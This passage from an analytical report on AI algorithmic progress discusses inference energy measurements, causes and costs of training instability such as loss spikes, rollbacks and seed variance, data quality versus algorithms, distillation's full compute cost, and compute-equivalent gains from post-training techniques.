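*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applies this formula to commercial services. For 19 services offering the same model, gpt-oss-120b, the result ranged from 6.2 to 38.4 joules. These are estimates, because outsiders cannot meter a provider's data centre. Gao and colleagues multiplied the hardware's rated power by an assumed utilisation (70% by default) and by the building's overhead, then divided by the speed at which tokens arrived. Part of the sixfold range may come from those assumptions. The paper also gives an H100's energy use as 0.1 to 1 watt-hour per token, or 360 to 3,600 joules. This must be a mistake, since its own results for gpt-oss-120b are 0.18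 to 0.62 joules per token.

Yang and Armour object to ratios of score to energy because they can favour cheap models that do poorly. An invented example shows the problem:

| Model | Joules per token | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Joules per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 500 | 25% | 400 |
| B | 0.3 | 3,000 | 90% | 1,000 |

Model A has the better ratio, although three-quarters of its answers are wrong. The ratio excludes the work of finding and correcting those answers. Running A again may not help if the remaining questions are too hard for it.

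Setting a minimum accuracy before comparing energy avoids most of this problem. Among the 29 configurations in Yang and Armour's study that scored at least 80% on competition mathematics, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours. Some of this 33-fold range is due to differences between machines rather than models.

### Progress over time

To measure algorithmic progress in energy, a researcher would run old and new models on the same machine and compare the energy each needs to reach the same score. None of the available trends makes this full comparison, and what is missing differs among them.

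For each year, Saad-Falcon and colleagues paired the best model that could run on a personal machine with a leading chip of the time. They define intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and they attribute a 3.1-fold gain to models and a 1.7-fold gain to hardware.

This split was calculated without holding the hardware fixed. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt shows that average power fell from about 293 watts in 2023 to 171 in 2025, a factor of 1.7. The split attributes all of the accuracy gain to models and all of the fall in power to hardware, although a model's design also affects how much power a chip draws.

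Intelligence per watt also leaves out time, so a model that takes twice as long at the same power scores the same but uses twice the energy. Accuracy per joule, which includes time, rose 18-fold, with about 3× from models and 5.9× from hardware. The hardware's share is larger because newer chips also generate answers faster. All these tests processed one request at a time, which suits a laptop but not a data centre.

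Google reports a much faster fall, with the energy of its median prompt dropping 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines, but they did not hold the quality of the answers constant. They found the median by ranking Google's models by energy per prompt and taking the model that served the middle prompt, so moving typical prompts to a smaller model would also have lowered the figure.

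Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per point of score across models released between July 2024 and August 2026. It rose by an estimated 7% to 77% a year, depending on the machine, but the estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The best models used between a fifth and a thirty-second as much energy per point as the oldest ones. Prices showed a similar contrast between the cheapest models and the full range on sale. The study includes too few models from before mid-2025 to establish a long-term rate.

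MLPerf Power provides the best evidence with hardware held fixed, but it measures improvements in the software that runs a given model. Tschand and colleagues compared identical data-centre systems in successive rounds of the benchmark. Energy efficiency improved in 89% of the comparisons, and by more than 50% in 18% of them.

### Training energy

Measured data on training are much scarcer. Of the 1,841 results that Tschand and colleagues analysed, only 12 were for training. Large training clusters have too many machines to give each its own external meter, so participants use the power readings their servers already record and may estimate the power of the network switches. The benchmark adds up the energy used over the whole run but leaves out data preparation, storage and any cooling outside the servers.

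In the training results, a faster run can use more energy. Participants fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on systems of three sizes. The largest had 64 times as many chips as the smallest and took 93% less time, but used 3.8 times as much energy. The chips spent more time communicating, and the network between them also drew power. A comparison of two training methods should therefore use the same number of chips as well as the same type.

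Twelve results are too few for a trend, and no long-running series tracks the measured energy needed to train a language model to a fixed loss. The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest, because every record uses the same type of machine. Its falling training times suggest a similar fall in energy only if average power stayed about the same, and its rules do not require contestants to measure power.

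## Training stability and reliable convergence

Most figures for training compute, time and energy are for runs that finished. Failed runs and repeated steps also use these resources. If two methods need the same compute for a successful run, the one that succeeds more often uses less compute on average to get a trained model.

### Divergence, spikes and random seeds

A run diverges when its loss starts rising and never recovers. The developer then has to start again with different settings or return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run.

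A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. Many runs recover from one within a few steps. According to *COPUS* (2026), some developers now leave narrow spikes alone and automatically return to a checkpoint after wide ones.

Runs that go smoothly can also end at different scores, because each one starts from random parameters and reads its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. This variation doesn't waste compute, but it limits how small an improvement an experiment can detect.

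### Why training becomes unstable

The simplest cause is an update that is too large for the shape of the loss. Suppose a single parameter is at distance w from its best value and the loss is ½ × h × w², where h is the curvature. With a learning rate of η, each update gives

new w = w − η × h × w = (1 − η × h) × w.

If the learning rate η times the curvature h is between 0 and 2, each step moves the parameter closer to its best value. If the product is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a curvature of 4, a learning rate of 0.4 multiplies the parameter's offset from its best value by −0.6 at each step, so training converges. A learning rate of 0.6 multiplies the offset by −1.4, so the loss almost doubles at each step.

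In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a training run can leave a steep region and settle in a flatter one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then the model settles where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2 ÷ 0.95 = 2.11. Whether loss spikes in large language models arise the same way is an open question.

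The optimizer can also cause a spike. AdamW scales each parameter's update using a running average of recent squared gradients (the gradient is the slope of the loss). If gradients suddenly grow, the updates are too large until the average catches up.

Other instabilities come from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Attention computes a logit for each pair of tokens by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If queries and keys grow too large, each token attends almost entirely to a single token, and training can fail. A remedy called qk-layernorm rescales queries and keys before the comparison.

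The output layer produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and these logits can drift to extreme values. A technique called z-loss discourages this by adding a small penalty to the loss, typically 0.0001 × (ln Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The penalty grows as Z moves away from 1.

Developers also take more general precautions, such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up), capping the size of the gradient (clipping) and limiting extreme values inside the network. When Google trained its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, the loss spiked about 20 times. After each spike, Google restarted training from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had come just before the spike.

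### Late failures and numerical precision

Some failures appear only near the end of a run. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, call these time-bomb spikes. In one example, they trained two models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends. The loss curves were nearly identical for most of training, but then the model with the higher learning rate failed and did not recover.

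Chen and colleagues traced these failures to rounding in the output layer. Because AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, the average output logit can drift during training. This drift is harmless in exact arithmetic, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps only two or three significant digits, so logits of 0.1 and 0.2 remain distinct while 100.1 and 100.2 both become 100.

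To test this explanation, they trained 28-million-parameter models with the output layer at three levels of precision, using five seeds. Models that stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first. Those with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and those with a 32-bit output layer remained stable. The logits grew in all three cases, which is good evidence that their growth destabilizes training only when combined with rounding.

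A 32-bit output layer is slow and needs more memory. Any of three less demanding changes also kept the rounding error small and eliminated the failures: adding z-loss, re-centring the output layer after each step, or using SGD with momentum instead of AdamW for that layer alone.

Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes, from which the run recovers. Skipping the batches that triggered them only delayed the next spike. The data may trigger such a spike, but the state of the model and optimizer makes the run vulnerable to it.

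These experiments used small models at deliberately high learning rates, so large runs may fail for other reasons. Still, some evidence from a larger model supports their results. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traced most of the spikes in a mixture-of-experts model to low numerical precision and extreme internal values. However, the rounding problems were in different parts of the model than in the small-scale experiments, including the encoding of word order.

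### Learning-rate sensitivity

Researchers can study some large-model failures with little compute by training small models at high learning rates. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced both kinds of logit growth this way, in one case with 2.4 million parameters. The remedies that had worked in large models also worked in small ones.

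Their measure, learning-rate sensitivity, is the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the best achievable loss across a range of learning rates:

sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*].

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the lowest loss at any rate in the range, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. The minimum prevents a diverged run from counting as worse than an untrained model. Wortsman and colleagues used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. An invented example, with a starting loss of 10.4, shows how it works:

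| Learning rate | Final loss, method A | Final loss, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | diverged (10.4) | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | diverged (10.4) | 3.4 |
| Sensitivity | 2.63 | 0.20 |

Both methods reach a loss of 3.0 at their best learning rate, so comparing their best runs would show no difference. But Method B is much easier to use if the best rate is unknown.

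Without qk-layernorm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a rate that is safe for a small model can make a large one diverge. With qk-layernorm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, and it rose faster when Wortsman and colleagues added layers than when they made the layers wider. They also predicted from the growth of attention logits in smaller models that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training it.

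Sensitivity matters less if the developer already knows a good learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues tested μParam, a method that keeps the best rate roughly constant as models get wider. It didn't reduce sensitivity, but it lets a developer find the rate on a small model and reuse it on wider ones. The sensitivity score also depends on the range of rates tested, and it is not the probability that a run will fail at the rate a developer would choose. Wortsman and colleagues studied only slow divergence, so their results provide little evidence about spikes.

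### The loss ratio and other measures of spikes

The loss ratio compares the current training loss with the lowest loss at any earlier step:

loss ratio at step t = ℓ(t) ÷ min ℓ(s), over all s < t.

A value well above 1 indicates a spike. Li, Zhang and He (2021) introduced this measure in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma* to compare ways of training copies of GPT-2. The table shows their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-103, and lower is better.

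| Method | Highest loss ratio | Steps with ratio above 1.2 | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard batch size | 2.10 | 0.04% | 341 hours | 13.89 |
| Batch 8× larger, learning rate 4× higher | 5.65 | 3.68% | 151 hours | 14.76 |
| The same, starting with short texts | 1.02 | 0% | 121 hours | 13.88 |

Larger batches made better use of the chips, but training became unstable and the model ended up worse. Starting with short texts and gradually lengthening them removed the spikes, and the model matched the original result in about a third of the time. Each configuration used the same seed, so the table does not show how much results vary between runs.

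A fixed threshold for the loss ratio ignores how noisy a run normally is. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses a score that adjusts for noise:

z = (current loss − recent median loss) ÷ (1.4826 × typical deviation from that median).

The typical deviation is a median, so a few extreme values barely affect it. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z stays below 2 for three steps. In one case the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, which is a ratio of only about 1.2 but gave a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected. A step with a high z is therefore unusual but may do no lasting harm.

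Training can also have problems that don't show up in the loss curve. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's score on MMLU-Pro fell by about 28 points without any spike in the loss, then recovered by the next test.

### Disturbing a run on purpose

Counting spikes shows only how a run behaved under the conditions it happened to encounter. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, deliberately disturbed runs and measured the response. In a simulated task where a two-legged robot learns to run, they briefly raised the learning rate of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO collapsed permanently, while SAC and TD3 continued to learn. All three had performed about equally well beforehand, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the difference.

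For each run, Zhang and colleagues measured how long performance took to return to its earlier level, how large the short-term spike was, and how far a combined summary of internal signals moved from normal. A brief rise in the learning rate caused a spike with an intensity of 5 and no delay in recovery. Flipping the gradient, which pushes the parameters the wrong way, caused a spike with an intensity of 219 and delayed recovery by 113 steps.

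The internal signals changed before performance collapsed, but Zhang and colleagues found this by looking back at completed runs, so they have not shown that the signals can be used to predict a failure. Their evidence that training can be fragile despite good final performance is also stronger for reinforcement learning than for language models, where they rely on published accounts of past incidents.

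Introducing a controlled disturbance has an advantage over waiting for spikes because every method gets the same test. Benchmark designers would need to choose the size of the disturbance carefully, since the same increase in learning rate can disrupt one optimizer much more than another.

### Forty rollbacks in one large run

Reports on large models suggest that instability remains common. K2-Horizon (unrelated to Kimi K2) includes a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, whose main training run lasted 450,000 steps in two phases. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest one. In 40 cases it went back further, by up to 4,217 steps, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike.

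The team later discarded parts of the run that contained 69% of the spikes in the first phase and 35% in the second, so those spikes don't appear in the final model's history. Anyone who looked only at the final loss curve would underestimate how unstable training had been.

Based on the published figures, the 40 rollbacks wasted between about 2% and about 36% of the run. The share would be about 2% if each rollback went back only slightly more than 250 steps, and about 36% if each matched the deepest rollback in its phase. The number of rollbacks is therefore a poor measure of how much of the run they wasted, and reports should also give the total number of repeated steps.

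A larger model can be more stable than a smaller one. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13 over the same number of training steps. The K2-Horizon team credits a new form of normalisation with substantially improving stability, but both models used it, so comparing them cannot show how much it helped.

The same failure can also recur. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the large model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538 spiked again. The run got past that point only after the team went back further, to step 196,000. It had problems again about a thousand steps later, and the team resumed from another checkpoint more than 40 times before going back further.

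DeepSeek reports a response with less overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). When a spike occurs, the system automatically rolls training back a short way. It then temporarily updates the router, which chooses the experts that process each token, separately from the rest of the model. DeepSeek describes the total overhead of this response as negligible. DeepSeek also limits extreme values in the activation function.

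### How much results vary between seeds

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.0082. Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order produced nearly as much variation.

Even a difference this small can hide a useful improvement. If an experimenter trains each of two methods once, the standard error of the difference in loss is √2 × 0.0082, or about 0.012. On the Chinchilla curve near 10²² FLOPs, reducing loss by 0.012 takes roughly 18% more compute. If large runs varied as much as these small ones, an experimenter could not reliably detect the 1.1-fold gain that Wen and colleagues measured for the best optimizers from a single pair of runs. Four runs of each method would halve the standard error.

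Benchmark scores can vary more than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting parameters changed. The usual error bar on a benchmark reflects only the limited number of questions, not this variation. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the error from using 1,000 questions was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

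Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses three seeds to test a short extra training stage on artificial data. Without this stage, the average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across seeds, while the gain from adding it ranged only from 1.7 to 1.9 points. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so with a single seed the stage could have appeared to either help or hurt.

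### The expected cost of failed runs

Suppose a successful run costs C and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p) ÷ p. If the developer notices each failure after a fraction q of the run, and then starts again from the beginning, the expected compute is

C + q × C × (1 − p) ÷ p = C × (1 + q × (1 − p) ÷ p).

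The table gives the expected compute as a multiple of C:

| Chance of success | Failure found after 5% of the run | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

If failures appear halfway through a run, raising the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95 cuts expected compute by a factor of about 1.3, although a successful run uses as much compute as before. If they appear after 5% of the run, the saving is only about 3%. Late failures like those Chen and colleagues studied waste the most compute.

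The independence assumption is often wrong. Suppose half of all configurations succeed 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. The average chance of success is still 0.60, but a developer who keeps retrying the same configuration will use 1.76C on average, not 1.33C, because the bad configurations fail repeatedly. K2-Horizon's repeated spikes at the same step are a real example of failures that depend on each other. However, a developer who learns from each failure can improve the odds of the next attempt and need less compute than the formula gives.

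Checkpoints also change the calculation. A developer who resumes from a checkpoint loses only the steps since it was saved, so it is better to add up the repeated steps directly:

total compute = C × (1 + repeated steps ÷ planned steps).

Expected compute also leaves out the risk of running out of money before a run succeeds. If failures are found halfway through a run, a budget of 1.5C covers one failed attempt and one full run. The chance of getting a finished model is then 84% if p is 0.60 and 99.75% if p is 0.95. For a developer who can afford only one large run, this difference may matter more than the 1.3-fold saving.

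Few developers can repeat a large training run, so p is hard to measure for large models. Even if ten out of ten runs succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers can train small models many more times, but the failure rate may differ from that of large models.

### Whether stability counts as progress

Stability counts as progress if it reduces the compute a developer should expect to spend. It can also make a better method usable at larger scale. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that combining smaller starting parameters with stronger weight decay improved benchmark scores but also caused loss spikes, which got worse as models grew. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they chose a less extreme setting and added two kinds of normalisation to control the spikes.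 The model's average score over 15 tests was 3.4 points higher than with conventional settings. The normalisation deserves part of the credit for this gain, even if it would not have improved a model that was already stable.

However, removing spikes is not valuable in itself. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) trained 84 small models on text in various orders and compared their loss ratios with their benchmark gains over random order. The correlation was slightly positive on all three datasets (0.10 to 0.20), whereas it should have been negative if spikes were harmful. Their best model also had more severe spikes than several weaker ones.

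That result may not apply to ordinary training. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that sorting the text made individual batches less varied, which would make the loss jump whenever the type of text changed. Such a jump need not mean that the optimizer has failed, so the cause of a spike matters more than its height. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the spikes came from larger batches and higher learning rates, and the unstable runs ended with worse models.

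Measured compute may already include the benefit of stability. Li and colleagues' method cut training from 341 hours to 121 because it allowed larger batches. The training time already includes this whole saving, so a separate bonus for fewer spikes would count it twice. Similarly, when InfiX-V1's developers began to limit extreme values partway through training, the loss soon fell below that of a run without the limit. An ordinary comparison of losses would already capture part of that benefit.

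Failed attempts are different, because comparisons of successful runs leave them out. Suppose a new optimizer needs 1.2 times less compute for a successful run but lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.60. If failures appear halfway through, the overall gain is

1.2 × 1.026 ÷ 1.333 ≈ 0.92,

so the developer should expect to spend about 8% more with the new optimizer than with the old one.

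## Better data, distillation and techniques that enable new capabilities

More reliable training is easy to express as a compute saving, because the developer gets the same model for less expected compute. Better data, distillation and techniques that make new kinds of model possible are harder to express this way. Better data changes which tasks a model is good at as well as how quickly it learns. Distillation moves much of the compute to another model. Some techniques produce results that would have needed more compute than anyone could afford with older methods, so there may be no earlier compute figure to compare with.

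### The argument that most progress comes from data

In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks.

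Millidge also cites AI laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most of it came from these laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and other experts to write questions, answers and explanations, and they buy copies of popular websites for AI agents to practise on.

He admits he offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also larger than Llama 2's, so the comparison does not isolate quality. But he proposes training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data with the same compute, which would settle the matter.

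*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. It crosses seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years. The oldest pair is GPT-2 and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest is OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The score is an average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. These are the savings at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs:

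| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

Better data saves much more compute than better models, as Millidge expected. However, multiplying the two savings gives 44×, three times the saving from making both changes together. The article describes the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations, but the compute savings were evidently not independent. One possible reason is that both improvements help less in small runs. A model with both matches the old result at under 10¹⁸ FLOPs, where each improvement may save less than at 10¹⁹.

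The balance could also shift at larger scales. A small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, less selective dataset, especially if strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. The experiment probably also understates progress in models, since every run used the same tokenizer and texts of at most 2,048 tokens. But it leaves out expert-written and synthetic data, which are central to Millidge's argument.

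### Better data or better use of data

Gundlach draws a different lesson from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and matched the largest GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens and the smallest one's with fewer than 10 billion. That looks like a three- to fourfold saving in tokens for the large model and a tenfold saving for the small one.

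But Karpathy's models also avoided GPT-2's repeated passes over the same text. OpenAI could have saved much of this compute by collecting more text of the same quality and choosing a better dataset size. Gundlach suspects that, with dataset size fixed, higher quality accounts for a factor of two to four. He concludes that how developers use data matters more than the data itself.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to label an improvement as data or as an algorithm. Collecting ten times as much web text improves the data, but Gundlach and colleagues count the Chinchilla rule, which gives the amount of text a model of a given size needs, as an algorithm.

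The comparisons published with FineWeb show how models trained on different datasets score on the same tests as training proceeds. Gundlach sees three phases in the curves. The better dataset first saves a large share of the training, then a roughly fixed number of tokens, and later the saving grows again. When the saving is fixed, the relative gain shrinks as training continues. If a better dataset always saves 20 billion tokens, it is twice as efficient when the old one needs 40 billion, but only 1.1 times as efficient when the old one needs 200 billion. A single multiplier for data therefore depends on how far into training the comparison is made.

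### Why the benchmark changes the answer

A dataset helps most on tests that resemble it. Gundlach cautions that FineWeb-Edu may be closer to what HellaSwag tests rather than better in general. Conversely, the Pile, a dataset from after 2019, did much worse than OpenWebText in the 2026 experiment. The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. It could well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

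Steven Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in the discussion below it, that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is based on models' prediction error on fixed texts. He thinks better training data reduces this error only slightly. If he is right, data explains little of that estimate, even if it explains most of the progress on mathematics and science exams. Gundlach also finds the argument for data more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

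Comparing finished models rarely shows whether a gain came from better algorithms or better data. One reader of Byrnes's article pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag scores, and took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the scores.

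### What distillation leaves out of the count

A distilled model, or "student", is trained either to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token or on text the teacher generated. It can appear to need very little compute to train.

DistilBERT is an early example. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model with 66 million parameters to imitate BERT, a Google language model with 110 million. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on a collection of language tests, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

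Adding BERT's own training brings the total to about 103%, so a developer who starts with neither model saves nothing. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's trained layers, and when Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, the score fell by 3.7 points. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's overall score, but it lost more on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3. A fair measure of the saving would compare DistilBERT with the model that reaches the same overall score of 77.0 without distillation and with the least compute. That model may have needed much less compute than BERT.

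Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost. With the usual approximation of two FLOPs per parameter for each token, it becomes

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameters, and D_S and D_T are the tokens each trains on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the cost of running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's training. Suppose a teacher with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens teaches a student with 1 billion parameters, which trains on 20 billion tokens:

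| What the count includes | FLOPs per student | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Running the teacher as well | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 |
| Teacher's training too, shared by 100 students | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 |
| Teacher's training too, for one student | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 52 |

Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that ordinary training always gives a single student a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute, if that total includes training the teacher. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then only up to an amount of compute that increases with the student's size. A company that needs a large model anyway can therefore save compute by distilling it. The saving in the first row is misleading only as an estimate of what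 it takes to reach that capability from scratch.

### Why distillation does not move the frontier in the same way

If a student nearly matches a 10²⁵-FLOP teacher with a thirtieth of the compute, a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs would count as having 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of effective compute, but it would probably still perform near the teacher's level. Distillation would then reduce the compute needed to match the teacher by a factor of 30, while barely improving the model that 10²⁵ FLOPs can produce. Based on Busbridge and colleagues' results, distillation may even do worse than ordinary training with that much compute.

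Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly tenfold gain for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They note that this method cannot improve the largest models because it needs a better model as the teacher.

This limit has exceptions. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the student outperformed its teacher. An outside check can also add information that the teacher lacks. In an experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, a small model learned programming from a larger model's solutions. Training on all the solutions raised its success rate from 7.5% to 21.5%. When a program first ran the solutions and removed those that failed, the rate rose to 38.2%. Synthetic data checked in this way could help extend the frontier, so it belongs in a different category from copying a teacher's answers.

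Distillation can also keep lowering costs for years after its invention. Replying to a reader of his article who expected only one large saving, Byrnes argued that each new generation of large models provides better teachers. A 40-billion-parameter student of a new model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an old one and cost less to run. He thinks this explains most of the fall in inference costs that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. If so, those costs will fall more slowly once the largest models stop improving.

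### When the old method could not do the job

FlashAttention and parallel training mattered partly because they made larger projects practical. Ordinary attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of n tokens needs n² scores. At two bytes per score, a table of these scores takes about 8 megabytes for 2,048 tokens and 34 gigabytes for 131,072 tokens. A model needs many such tables, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks and never stores a whole table.

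Parallel training solves a similar problem for large models. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so no single chip can hold them, let alone train the model. Gundlach gives this as a reason developers invest so much in faster attention and better parallelism, although he found only small savings from such changes when he analyzed the NanoGPT speedrun. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* likewise suggests that work on models, including their stability, mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable.

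An analyst who looks only at loss can miss this. In his 2024 blog post, Ho observes that prediction error fell fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale, while the length of text that models could handle grew slowly until about 2022, when FlashAttention appeared, and then rose sharply.

The older method could often have done the job in principle, only very slowly. Byrnes explains that beyond a certain text length, the memory demands of the original transformer push utilisation towards zero. If two methods need the same FLOPs on the same chips, then

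gain in time = new utilisation ÷ old utilisation.

If the new method has 40% utilisation and the old one has 20%, the gain is 2. If longer texts reduce the old method's utilisation to 0.4%, the gain is 100, and it grows without limit as that utilisation approaches zero. An analyst can therefore get almost any figure by choosing the text length.

A compute-equivalent gain measured on benchmarks can grow without limit in a similar way. Suppose a technique adds 10 points to a score, and ten times as much training compute adds b points without it. The gain is then 10^(10/b):

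| Points from ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2× |
| 10 | 10× |
| 5 | 100× |
| 1 | 10,000,000,000× |
| 0 | undefined |

The technique is equally useful in every row. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high figure may therefore mean only that extra compute barely improves results on that test. They consider the measure meaningless for tasks that a plain language model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment.

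### Estimates for post-training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so analysts have tried to put a number on them anyway. Epoch AI's summary of Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey gives a typical gain of 5× to 30× on relevant benchmarks. Individual results vary much more:

| Technique | Test | Estimated gain |
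|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | above 26× |
| | Two other tests | about 2× |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | Wikipedia articles | 43× |
| | Two other datasets | almost none |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | School mathematics | about 5× |
| | Competition mathematics | above 67× |
| Training a checker on each step of a solution | Mathematics | about 8× |

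Many of these figures depend on which models were available to compare. Google's PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. When an improved 8-billion version beat the plain 540-billion one, Davidson and colleagues recorded a gain above 540 ÷ 8, or about 67. The largest PaLM was also trained on too little text for its size, so it was easy to beat. They found smaller gains from prompting newer models to reason step by step.

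Extrapolation gives even less reliable figures. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a line through the PaLM results, they estimated that training on cleaned scientific text gave a gain of 1,700× on competition mathematics. Also choosing the most common of many answers raised the estimate to 1.2 million×. They regard some of these estimates as implausible. The 3,900× figure for InstructGPT is the product of separate gains of 30× and 130×, and no one trained a model with 3,900 times GPT-3's compute to check it.

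A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), covers reasoning training. It fits an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about nine times as much. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a range of 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

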